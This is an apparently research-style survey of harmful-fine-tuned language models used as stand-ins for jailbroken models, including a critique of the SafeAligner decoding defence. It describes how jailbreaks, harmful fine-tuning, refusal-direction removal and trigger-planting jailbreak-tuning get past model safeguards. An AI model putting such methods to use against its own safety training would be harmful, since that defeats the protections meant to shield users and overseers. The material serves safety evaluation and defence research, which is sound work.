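# Models fine-tuned to produce harmful outputs as stand-ins for jailbroken models

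## Jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and the claims a stand-in model must support

A harmful-output model is a language model that someone has altered, usually by training it further on harmful data, so that it answers requests an ordinary assistant would refuse. Safety researchers build these models as stand-ins for jailbroken models, which are harder to study. A jailbroken model is an ordinary model whose safeguards a user has bypassed with a cleverly written prompt. Some defences compare a harmful-output model with a safe one, word by word, to identify the words that lead towards a harmful answer. Evaluators retrain a copy of a model to estimate how badly the original's safeguards could fail. Other researchers use harmful-output models to generate harmful answers to study. Each use assumes that the retrained model resembles the jailbroken one in a different respect, and evidence that they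 are alike in one respect may do little to show that they are alike in another.

### How a model begins an answer, and how it refuses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the user's request x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the model adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product:

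P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each token affects the probabilities of all later tokens, so the opening strongly affects the rest of the answer. An answer that starts with "Sure" is likely to continue quite differently from one that starts with "I cannot". A *token preference* is the probability that a model gives each possible next token, compared with the probability another model gives it. If a safe model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and a harmful-output model gives it 0.80, the harmful-output model has a strong preference for "Sure".

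Developers begin with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and then train it on sample replies and on human judgments of which of two replies is better. For harmful requests the better reply is a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at what this training changes. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then walked through a collection of harmful answers position by position and measured how far the safety-trained model's predictions departed from the base model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is the sum over all tokens v of P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)]. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small after that. They also forced the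 base version of Llama-2, which had no refusal training at all, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Refusal training of this kind seems mostly to change how an answer begins. (The harmful answers in the comparison came, as it happens, from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a harmful-output model had already supplied part of the evidence.)

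Newer safety training methods can affect tokens later in a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with direct preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Averaged over three models, the suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 under the standard technique and 9.0 under the staged one. A stand-in that matches a jailbroken Llama-2 in its first few tokens might therefore be a poor guide to a model whose safety training also affects later tokens.

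### Two ways past a refusal

A prompt attack, or jailbreak, is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, without changing the model's weights. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAligner*, a defence that uses one safe-tuned and one harmful-tuned helper model, sort these attacks into human design, encoding and prompt optimisation. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A role-play attack, which is a common form of human design, asks for a scene in which two librarians gossip about the last chapter. An encoding attack puts the plain question in Morse code, or in a language that hardly appears in the safety training data. A prompt-optimisation attack keeps the plain question and adds a string of odd words and punctuation, which a program has found by trying many strings and keeping those that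 make an opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable. Qi and colleagues attribute the success of this last method to shallow refusal training, which does little to stop the rest of an answer once it has an affirmative opening.

Harmful fine-tuning instead changes the weights, by training the model further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The training minimises the sum of −log P(answer | request) over those pairs, which raises the probability of answers that the model would earlier have refused to give. Qi and colleagues found that here too the predictions for the first few tokens moved the most, which is probably the best initial reason to expect a fine-tuned model to behave like a jailbroken one. However, the jailbroken model is processing a story, a cipher or a string of gibberish when it produces the harmful answer, while the fine-tuned model is processing a plain question.

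The method dates from October 2023, when two groups showed that a small amount of harmful data can undo refusal training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open chat models from five organisations on 100 question-and-answer pairs. The original models broke their safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of 200 test questions, and the fine-tuned ones on at least 98%, even though the questions came from three categories of harm absent from the training pairs. The models mostly kept their general ability; Llama-2-13B-Chat's average over six ordinary benchmarks, for example, fell from 55.8 to 55.1. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used a smaller Llama-2 model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten harmful examples raised the share of test instructions that drew a maximally harmful answer from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5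 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8% and 80.0%. Even a popular instruction-following dataset with no harmful purpose raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. These percentages describe 2023 models, which developers have long since replaced.

### Why testing prompts is not enough

Evaluators cannot test every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of just 20 tokens, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that such strings far outnumber the particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour found in testing is therefore only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and untested prompts may produce much worse behaviour. Showing that the model is safe would require an upper bound.

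A single response to a prompt can also mislead, because sampling is random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, their stricter automated judge found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one for half of the requests. The 50% is a rough figure, because some of the responses were incoherent or off topic and the researchers had not checked that judge against human labels. Still, one refusal is clearly weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time.

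Structural engineers plan for loads well above those they expect a building to bear. Che and colleagues apply the same idea to models by testing them with tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activations instead of its input. Harmful fine-tuning is one such attack. The researchers hope it will give a *conservative estimate*, meaning one at least as high as the model's true vulnerability to prompts. This is an empirical claim, and it can only be checked against prompt attacks that somebody has run. Those attacks give only a lower bound on the vulnerability, so the check shares some of that bound's weakness.

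### How researchers count a success

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to answer. A *judge*, which can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, decides what counts as an answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 0 or 1. They distinguish it from the true standard of success, which the judge only approximates. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that two rates are worth comparing only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each rate estimates its own probability well. Comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one, for example, would fail the first condition.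 Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks on model weights because these need a different set-up, which a comparison between fine-tuning and prompting would also need.

Attack success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that are all called attack success rate: the average over N attempts at each request, the share of requests for which any of N attempts succeeds, and the share for which any of several variants of the attack succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% over 90 attempts, although the attack itself is no better.

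The choice of judge makes an even larger difference. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 responses examined from one target model, Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

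*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had measured this error against human scores. Five labellers scored 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and phrase matching scored them 0.484 too high on average, against 0.012 for the paper's own judge, StrongREJECT. Better judges exist now, but they still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels, running five on the same underlying model so that only the method of judging differed. On 330 responses that contained no outright refusals, the most accurate judge, JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with people 95.2% of the time. The yes-or-no judge from JailbreakBench agreed with people 85.5% of the time overall, but on only 64.7% of the responses it labelled successful jailbreaks.

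Many judges score answers on a scale instead of simply labelling them harmful or safe, and the scales differ between papers. In their 2023 fine-tuning study, Qi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and defined the *harmfulness rate* as the share of answers that received a 5. An answer scored 4 therefore adds to the average score but not to the rate. The human raters of Yang and colleagues also used 5 for extreme harm. Huang and colleagues reverse the scale, with 1 for highly unsafe and 5 for completely safe, so an average of 4.8 means very safe answers in their paper and very harmful ones in the other two.

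StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1, with a refusal scoring 0. For anything else, the judge marks how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is (s + c − 2) / 8. An answer with marks of 4 and 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625, and would count as a success for researchers who use a threshold of 0.5. The formula subtracts 2 so that a vacuous answer with two marks of 1 scores 0, the same as a refusal.

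### Five things "valid proxy" can mean

When a paper treats a harmful-output model as a proxy for a jailbroken one, it may rely on any of the following claims.

- Token claim: the tokens that the harmful-output model favours are the ones that jailbreaks bring out.
- Transfer claim: those token preferences carry over to other models, including models of another size or family.
- Mechanism claim: the harmful-output model and the jailbroken model fail through the same internal process.
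- Prediction claim: the success of fine-tuning attacks on a set of models ranks those models by their vulnerability to prompts, or bounds that vulnerability from above.
- Output claim: the harmful answers of the two models resemble each other in content and quality.

A defence that corrects a target model's next-token probabilities needs the token claim. It also needs the transfer claim if its helper models differ from the target, but it could work without the mechanism claim. Evaluators need the prediction claim and should say whether they mean ranking or bounding, because these are separate properties. A researcher who trains a harm detector on generated text needs the output claim. There is already some reason to doubt that claim, because Souly and colleagues found that prompt attacks tend to lower the quality of a model's answers, whereas a model with its safety training removed often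 answered well. The mechanism claim would support the others in untested cases, since a shared cause is a reason to expect shared effects. But Che and colleagues caution that tampering and prompt attacks may be less alike in mechanism than in success rate.

Fine-tuned stand-ins can give an upper bound on how often jailbreaks succeed and still rank models wrongly. In an invented example, models A, B and C all refuse to name the murderer in the detective novel. Researchers fine-tune a copy of each on short, blunt spoilers, then try every role-play prompt they can think of on the originals. The fine-tuned copies answer 92%, 95% and 97% of the test questions, while the best prompt succeeds on 75%, 60% and 20%. Each copy's score is higher than the best prompt's success rate on the original, but the scores rank the models in reverse order, so C looks the easiest to jailbreak when it is the hardest.

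A's fine-tuned copy begins with "Sure" with probability 0.90. The original does so with probability 0.80 under role-play and 0.01 in reply to the plain question, so the token claim holds, at least for the opening word. But C begins its compliant answers with "Certainly", so the preference for "Sure" is of little use there. In A, the role-play prompt prevents the request from being classified as a request for a spoiler, while fine-tuning leaves the classification intact but stops it from leading to a refusal. The fine-tuned copy also names the murderer in one correct sentence, while the role-play prompt produces a page of gossip that names the wrong person as the murderer half the time.

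## How models are fine-tuned to produce harmful outputs

Researchers usually make a harmful-output model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce particular answers. The model stops refusing, but it also picks up the wording, length and quality of those answers, and any of these can make it differ from a jailbroken model. In the detective-novel example, the fine-tuned copy gave its spoiler in one short sentence because the researchers had trained it on short spoilers.

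### What the supervised objective teaches

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compare three ways of making a safety-trained model harmful. Written out term by term, their supervised objective is

L(θ) = −E [ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over all the training pairs. This is the −log P(answer | request) that harmful fine-tuning minimises, with a separate term for each token of the supplied answer. Its usual name is the *cross-entropy loss*.

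The formula has no term for harm or refusal. Suppose the supplied answer begins "Sure, it was the gardener". A model that refuses might give "Sure" a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the loss. A model that already reveals the murderer, but usually opens with "The gardener did it", might give "Sure" a probability of 0.05, which adds 3.0. Training will change this second model too, even though it had no refusal to remove. In a 200-token answer, nearly all the terms in the loss come from tokens after the model has started to comply.

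*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether leading models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, warns that this kind of training can change a model's style dramatically. The problem is worst when the training answers come from a much weaker model, because the stronger model learns to write like the weaker one.

However, imitation cannot be the whole explanation. In *GradShield*, a paper on filtering harmful examples out of fine-tuning data, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the most likely first token of models' answers to harmful questions. Before training, it was "I" for every question in two Llama models and for about 85% of questions in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on harmful answers, it was almost always "Sure". The researchers then rewrote all the harmful training answers to begin "I can help with this". The model's logit for "Sure" (its score for that token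 before conversion to a probability) still rose significantly. Training on one compliant opening therefore seems to raise the logits of others too, which mildly supports the token claim. But a token's probability also depends on the logits of other tokens, and the researchers do not report how probable "Sure" became in this test.

### SafeAligner's Intruder, from data to model

Huang and colleagues call SafeAligner's safe helper model the Sentinel and its harmful one the Intruder. They collected 1,171 harmful queries from six open datasets, mostly from *Shadow Alignment* (500) and DAN (390). GPT-4 wrote a safe answer to each. To get harmful answers, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs from *Shadow Alignment* and had the resulting model answer all 1,171 queries.

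Six people then checked the answers in three pairs. They kept a query if GPT-4's answer was harmless and the fine-tuned Llama-3's answer was harmful, and discussed their disagreements. This left 628 queries, or 54%. Each pair checked about 390 queries, and each person spent about six hours, or slightly less than a minute for each query and its two answers.

The last step was to train the two helpers by *low-rank adaptation*. This method leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A contain far fewer numbers than W, so training them takes little compute. Huang and colleagues trained the Sentinel on the safe answers and the Intruder on the harmful ones. They also gave each helper its own *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, to encourage safety in the Sentinel and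 harm in the Intruder. They trained such helpers from Llama-3, Phi-3 and four sizes of Qwen1.5.

The opposed system prompts make it hard to know how much of the Intruder's behaviour comes from fine-tuning. A harmful system prompt might produce some of the same token preferences in a model without fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues suggest trying prompts in place of training. In their ablations, they vary the size of the helpers, the size of the target model and the strength of the correction, but not the system prompts. The source of the behaviour matters for the comparison with jailbreaks, because a model made harmful by its prompt is much closer to a jailbroken model than one made harmful by its weights.

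### Harmful answers that no jailbreak produced

The answers used to train the Intruder came from another model fine-tuned to produce harmful outputs. That model was trained on the 100 question-answer pairs of Yang and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the answers came from text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model that readily answered sensitive questions. Yang and colleagues preferred machine-written answers partly because they were cheap and partly because such text has low entropy, meaning it is predictable, which makes it easier for a model to learn without damaging its other abilities.

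The text passed from text-davinci-001 to Llama-3 to the Intruder, and no jailbroken model wrote any of it. The inputs do not look like jailbreaks either. The 628 queries average 12 to 17 tokens, depending on the category of harm, which is enough for a plain question but hardly enough for a role-play scene or a cipher.

This creates a risk of circular reasoning. If researchers define harmful tokens as those the Intruder favours, then check that definition against answers from the fine-tuned Llama-3, the two will agree because one model learned from the other. Only text from real jailbreaks can test the token claim. Huang and colleagues tested the finished defence against five kinds of jailbreak, so the circularity does not invalidate their results, but it does mean there was less reason to expect them beforehand. They could have reduced the problem by training the Intruder on harmful answers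 that successful jailbreaks drew from the target models.

The manual filter narrowed the data further by removing queries that the fine-tuned Llama-3 still refused or answered harmlessly, so the Intruder learned only from requests on which fine-tuning had worked. A jailbreak might succeed on different requests.

Authorship is a further confound, and perhaps a more serious one. GPT-4 wrote all the Sentinel's answers, and a fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote all the Intruder's. If the Intruder gives a token a higher probability than the Sentinel does, the token may be typical of harmful answers or just typical of Llama-3. When the helpers are Qwen or Phi models, the Intruder has also learned the phrasing of another model family. *SafeDecoding* (2024), an earlier defence that adjusts a model's token probabilities using one safety-trained copy, avoided public fine-tuning datasets for a related reason.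 Training on such data often shifts the token distribution, especially for the first tokens, so the copy's most likely tokens may differ from the original model's.

### Long harmful answers and short safe ones

The harmful answers are on average about eleven times as long as the safe ones. Across the eight categories that Huang and colleagues list, the average length ranges from 14.5 to 21.4 tokens for safe answers and from 183.5 to 272.3 for harmful ones. Weighted by the number of queries in each category, the overall averages are about 19 and 218 tokens.

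Comparing the two helpers will therefore partly measure a preference for stopping. For example, when a target model is 20 tokens into a harmless explanation of how to prune roses, the Sentinel has learned to end its answers at about this point, while the Intruder has learned to continue for another 200 tokens. The token that ends an answer would then look safe, and almost any continuation would look harmful. The same could happen to numbered steps, headings and phrases such as "in addition", which are common in long answers and rare in one-line refusals. These are predictions from the data, and Huang and colleagues do not report testing them. A good test would use long safe answers, such as ones that explain the danger and offer an alternative, so that length no longer distinguished the two sets.

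Huang and colleagues report the Sentinel's scores on MT-bench, a set of 80 ordinary questions, when it works alone. Its average score was 30% to 46% lower than the original model's, depending on the model's size. For the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score for depth (how detailed and thorough an answer is) fell from 3.49 to 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5. These results fit the idea that training on short refusals affects responses to more than harmful requests. The researchers attribute the general decline to a learned habit of refusing. The short training answers may also have contributed, but the two causes can't be separated using these scores.

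Most datasets of refusals and harmful answers probably share this imbalance in length. *HarmRLVR* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to make models harmful, also notes that refusals are typically short and harmful answers long. In its method, the difference in length affects how much each token counts in training.

### Do the training queries overlap with the test queries?

The appendix to *SafeAligner* lists eight datasets. Huang and colleagues took their training queries from six and kept the other two for testing. The test datasets are AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HEx-PHI (330 harmful instructions), which also appears in Qi and colleagues' work on shallow refusal training. The training and test datasets could still contain the same requests in different words, and Huang and colleagues do not report a search for near-duplicates.

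One of the six sources, a set of 36 queries labelled SeedRejection, seems likely to be the seed set that *SafeDecoding* describes, which also has 36 queries and was written to avoid words and requests similar to those in AdvBench. It makes up only 3% of the 1,171 queries, and the paper describes no similar precaution for the rest. Some near-duplicates of AdvBench requests are quite likely, since 130 of the final 628 queries concern malware and 72 concern fraud, and AdvBench also has requests about phishing and malicious bots.

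Overlap between the training queries and AdvBench would make the Intruder look more general than it is, because a model trained on an answer to almost the same request will assign higher probability to that answer's tokens. Yang and colleagues turned their own questions into vectors that represent meaning and grouped similar ones to make their training set more varied. The same technique could easily be used to compare the training queries with AdvBench.

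### Other ways to make a model harmful

Some methods avoid supplied answers altogether. In reinforcement learning with a judge's reward, researchers need harmful requests and a judge, and the model writes its own answers. The aim is to maximise

J(θ) = E [ R(x, y) ]

where y is an answer that the model has sampled for request x, and R is the judge's score, which is higher for a more harmful answer. Kabir and Tiganj use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation*, which samples several answers to the same request and compares each score r with the group's average r̄. The advantage of an answer is (r − r̄)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 5, for instance, the average is 2, the standard deviation is about 1.7, and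 the advantages are about −0.6 for each of the first three and +1.7 for the last. If all four are refusals with a score of 1, the model has nothing to learn from them.

The method therefore does little to train behaviour that the model hardly ever produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which trained models on simulated user feedback with the same algorithm, makes the point that training can only reinforce behaviour the model already generates consistently, so earlier safety training limits what the model explores. This may be an advantage in a stand-in, because a jailbroken model also writes its own harmful answers and has not been taught the phrasing of text-davinci-001. But the judge's preferences now influence the training, so if the judge rewards long or confident answers, the model will learn to write them.

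Researchers can remove a model's *refusal direction* without using answers or a judge. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record its internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusal, and the researchers edit the weights so that the model can no longer add anything along it. Kabir and Tiganj call this *abliteration*. It involves no training on behaviour, so the content and style of harmful answers come from what the original model had learned. The method depends on refusal being concentrated in that direction, but Kabir and Tiganj cite recent work in which refusal involves several independent directions.

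Fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect, even though the model never trains on a harmful answer. The effect is unreliable. Qi and colleagues found a substantial effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but Pandey, Simko and colleagues found a much smaller one in Llama 3.1 8B in *Accidental Vulnerability* (2026). They fine-tuned the model on different datasets and ran three automated prompt attacks on each version. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the original, 20.4% after training on 52,002 ordinary instructions, and 21.7% after training on legal or cybersecurity text. Increases this small would be of very little use to an evaluator who wanted a model without safeguards.

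A more recent method, *jailbreak-tuning*, combines fine-tuning with prompting. *It's the Thought that Counts* describes attaching a jailbreak prompt to each harmful request in the training data and pairing the result with a harmful answer. This makes the model a closer stand-in in one respect, since it processes the same kind of input as a jailbroken model, but it leaves the response to plain requests largely untrained. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that a version of GPT-4 trained this way changed little under normal prompting, so the jailbreak prompt had become a trigger for the harmful behaviour. Such a model could appear safe in a test that used only plain questions.

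### How the choice of data changes the model

Models fine-tuned on the same number of harmful examples can differ greatly in how harmful their answers are. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries. When the harmful examples came from LAT-Harmful, a public set of harmful questions with direct answers, the model answered 98% of the test questions without a refusal phrase. When they came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which includes toxic content but fewer direct instructions to produce harmful material, the figure was 16%, up from 4% before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.96 for the first model and 1.31 for the second, so only the first would be useful as a stand-in for a jailbroken model.

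The training data does not need to be explicitly harmful. Another 100 examples changed how the model described its own identity and contained no obviously harmful content. The model trained on them answered an average of 75% of test questions without a refusal phrase over five training runs. The researchers trained this model more intensively than the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

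Pandey and colleagues found a similar spread between two datasets of nearly 5,000 harmful examples each, although they stopped training at the same loss in every case. The three prompt attacks succeeded on average 42.5% of the time on the model trained on LAT-Harmful and 61.7% of the time on the model trained on a set from the company Gray Swan. Hu and colleagues reported 98% for LAT-Harmful, but they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, while Pandey and colleagues used a trained classifier and a different set of requests, some of them for copyrighted song lyrics. Readers can therefore learn rather little about how harmful a model is from the name of its training dataset alone.

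Response length may partly explain why attack success differs between datasets. Across the six datasets that Pandey and colleagues used, response length in tokens had a rank correlation of 0.714 with attack success. Their p-value of 0.0009 is roughly what 18 data points would give, presumably from six datasets and three attacks, but those points contain only six different values for length. Word variety in the responses had an equally strong negative correlation (−0.714), so the study cannot distinguish the effect of long responses from that of repetitive ones. The toxicity of the responses had a similar correlation with attack success, at 0.701.

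Harmful content seems to matter separately from the length of the training examples. The ordinary instruction data has about 126 tokens per example and LAT-Harmful about 111, yet attacks succeeded twice as often on the model trained on LAT-Harmful. The Gray Swan data has about 311 tokens per example, so length may help explain why it weakened the model more than LAT-Harmful did, but with only two harmful datasets this is little more than a guess.

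The topic of the training requests seems to matter less under reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj trained each model on eight requests from a single category, such as deception or violent extremism, and tested it on 16 categories. The average harm score was about 4.6 out of 5, and the models were only slightly more harmful in the category they had trained on. The model trained on privacy requests was the main exception. This breadth would be useful in a stand-in, because a jailbreak can be used for any kind of request. But Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so it is unclear how stable the result is.

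The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning needs more caution. Both methods used the same pool of 64 harmful requests and produced models with harm scores close to 5. But supervised fine-tuning reached that level more slowly, and the extra training did more damage to the model. The two methods also used different training settings. Some of the differences between the resulting models may therefore come from the length and settings of the training rather than from the methods themselves.

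## How token preferences are read from a harmful-output model

SafeAligner uses only the probabilities that the Intruder gives to each possible next token, so users never see text the Intruder writes. It compares these probabilities with the Sentinel's to correct the target model. Huang and colleagues call a token harmful if it tends to lead a model towards harmful content, even if the word itself is not offensive or dangerous, and beneficial if it tends to lead towards safe content. They based these definitions on earlier attacks that made models comply by forcing them to begin with words such as "Sure" or "okay".

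### The two formulas

At each step the target model, the Sentinel and the Intruder give every token v in the vocabulary a probability. With P_T, P_S and P_I for the three sets of probabilities, the first formula gives what Huang and colleagues call the *response difference vector*:

D(v) = P_S(v) − P_I(v)

D is positive for a token that the Sentinel prefers more strongly than the Intruder does, and negative for the reverse. The second formula mixes this difference with the target's own probabilities:

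M(v) = (1 − α) P_T(v) + α D(v)

The weight α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 0, the target model chooses tokens as usual, and when it is 1, the target model's own probabilities have no effect. Huang and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.7 in their experiments on model size. All three models must share a vocabulary because the formulas compare their probabilities token by token.

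Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the values of D add up to 0 and the values of M add up to 1 − α. Some values of M can also be negative, so M is a set of scores rather than probabilities, which matters when the defence picks a token from it.

Subtracting the Intruder's probabilities without adding the Sentinel's would damage ordinary text, because the Intruder also writes ordinary English. In the middle of a sentence about pruning roses, for example, all three models might give "the" a probability of 0.90, while the target gives "a" 0.04 and the helpers each give it 0.01. With α at 0.5 and only the Intruder subtracted, "the" would score 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 and "a" would score 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015, so the defence would wrongly pick "a". With the full difference, the helpers' probabilities cancel out and "the" keeps a score of 0.45. Adding the Sentinel's probabilities without subtracting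 the Intruder's would carry the Sentinel's tendency to refuse into harmless answers.

The cancellation removes only what the two helpers have in common. If they differ in preferred length or phrasing, as the training data suggests, D will include those differences too. Huang and colleagues expect D to be close to zero for harmless questions, and their results on two general benchmarks mostly support this. The average scores of the corrected Qwen and Phi-3 models fell by 5% at most, and Llama-3's hardly changed. Depth scores, which should suffer most if the Sentinel's preference for short answers carried over, fell by 0.03 to 0.27 points out of 5 for Qwen and Phi-3. The length of the training answers therefore seems to harm the finished defence less than it might have.

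They also claim that the subtraction makes a harmful token's value negative or very small even when the Sentinel favours that token. This is too strong, because it holds only if the Intruder favours the token about as much or more. If the Sentinel gives the token 0.30 and the Intruder gives it 0.10, the difference D is +0.20 and the correction makes the harmful token more likely.

### A worked example

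Suppose only four first tokens matter in the detective-novel example. "I" begins a refusal, "Sure" begins a direct answer, "Chapter" begins a story, and "The" could begin almost any response. One prompt is the plain question with a string of odd words added, and the other asks for the story about the two librarians. The example uses invented numbers and sets α to 0.5.

| Token | Sentinel | Intruder | Difference | Target, odd string | Corrected | Target, story | Corrected |
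|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.435 |
| "Sure" | 0.04 | 0.86 | −0.82 | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.385 |
| "Chapter" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| "The" | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With the odd string and no correction, the target would have begun with "Sure". The correction raises the score of "I" to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.57 and lowers the score of "Sure" to 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.82 = −0.11, so the target begins with "I" and refuses.

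With the story, the target still begins with "Chapter" despite the correction. Neither helper has a preference about "Chapter", since the Intruder was trained on plain questions and direct answers. The token therefore scores 0.44, half its original probability, which is slightly more than the 0.435 for "I". Suppressing "Sure" doesn't help, because the target would not have produced it anyway.

A slightly higher α would reverse the result. "I" overtakes "Chapter" once 0.84α exceeds 0.85(1 − α), at an α of about 0.503. However, a higher α also gives the helpers more influence over responses to harmless story requests. At an α of 0.5, D for "I" would have to exceed 0.85 before a target this confident in "Chapter" refused. At 0.7, a value of about 0.36 would be enough, so a Sentinel with only a moderate preference for refusing crime fiction could block an innocent request.

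The example also favours the defence by giving the helpers the same probabilities for both prompts. In practice the helpers receive the jailbreak prompt too, and its story may shift their probabilities as it does the target's. If the Sentinel gave "I" 0.40 and "Chapter" 0.54, and the Intruder gave them 0.02 and 0.64, refusal would need an α of about 0.64. The defence therefore depends on the Sentinel resisting a jailbreak that has already worked on the target, at least enough for its probabilities to differ clearly from the Intruder's.

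### From scores to a token

Huang and colleagues' third formula applies a softmax to the scores M to adapt the method to different sampling rules. A softmax replaces each score m with eᵐ and divides by the total, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities. It is usually applied to logits, where a gap of 10 between two tokens is normal. Here the scores all lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 2.

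Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, nearly all of which would score close to 0 and so contribute about e⁰ = 1 each to the total. In the example with the odd string, "I" has a score of 0.57 and contributes about 1.77. Its probability would be roughly 1 in 72,000, and that of "Sure" roughly 1 in 143,000, so sampling from these probabilities would produce gibberish.

The softmax keeps the tokens in the same order, though, so it doesn't change which token is chosen under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable one. The appendix to *SafeAligner* states that the experiments used greedy decoding unless otherwise specified, so the problem doesn't affect the published results. The claim that researchers can freely combine the method with other sampling rules is harder to accept. Even if sampling were restricted to the four tokens in the example, "I" would have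 a probability of only 38%, and "Sure" would still have 19%. A simple fix would be to set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, which would give "I" 93% and "Sure" 0%.

SafeAligner also corrected different numbers of tokens in different experiments, up to the first 512 of each answer for the safety scores but only two for the time measurements. With two corrected tokens, the average time per token was 1.06 to 1.18 times that of the undefended model. Correcting every token would presumably take longer, since both helpers must run at every step. Two tokens might be enough for safety if the helpers differed mostly at the very start of an answer, but Huang and colleagues do not give safety scores for the two-token version.

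### Where the disagreement occurs

There is good evidence from other models that the disagreement comes early. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer more than 95% of harmful questions and compared it with the original. They gave both models the same question and the same partial answer, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' next-token probabilities. Over 500 samples, the average divergence was largest at the first tokens and then declined. The pattern was the same when the question came with an adversarial prompt.

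Qi and colleagues had found a similar decline between a safety-trained model and its base version. The measurement by Zhao, Yang and colleagues is more relevant to SafeAligner because one of the two models is a harmful-output model. They also found that the safe and harmful models shared over half of their ten most probable tokens, and that the overlap grew as the answer became longer. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning mostly reranks tokens that were already likely and adds few new ones. However, the overlap ignores how probable each token is, so two models can have the same top tokens and opposite preferences, as the Sentinel and Intruder do with their top four tokens in the worked example.

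The simplest explanation of both results is that the contrast mainly reflects the difference between refusing and complying. Once an answer has begun "Sure, the murderer is", the safe model continues it in much the same way as the harmful one. A defence based on the difference between them then has only a small difference to use, even if the most harmful content is still to come. In the story example, D would probably be small for the rest of the chapter, even where a librarian names the murderer. This is an inference from Llama-2, because Huang and colleagues do not report the divergence between their helpers by position. Their Sentinel was trained on very short refusals and might be less likely than Llama-2-7B-Chat to continue a harmful answer.

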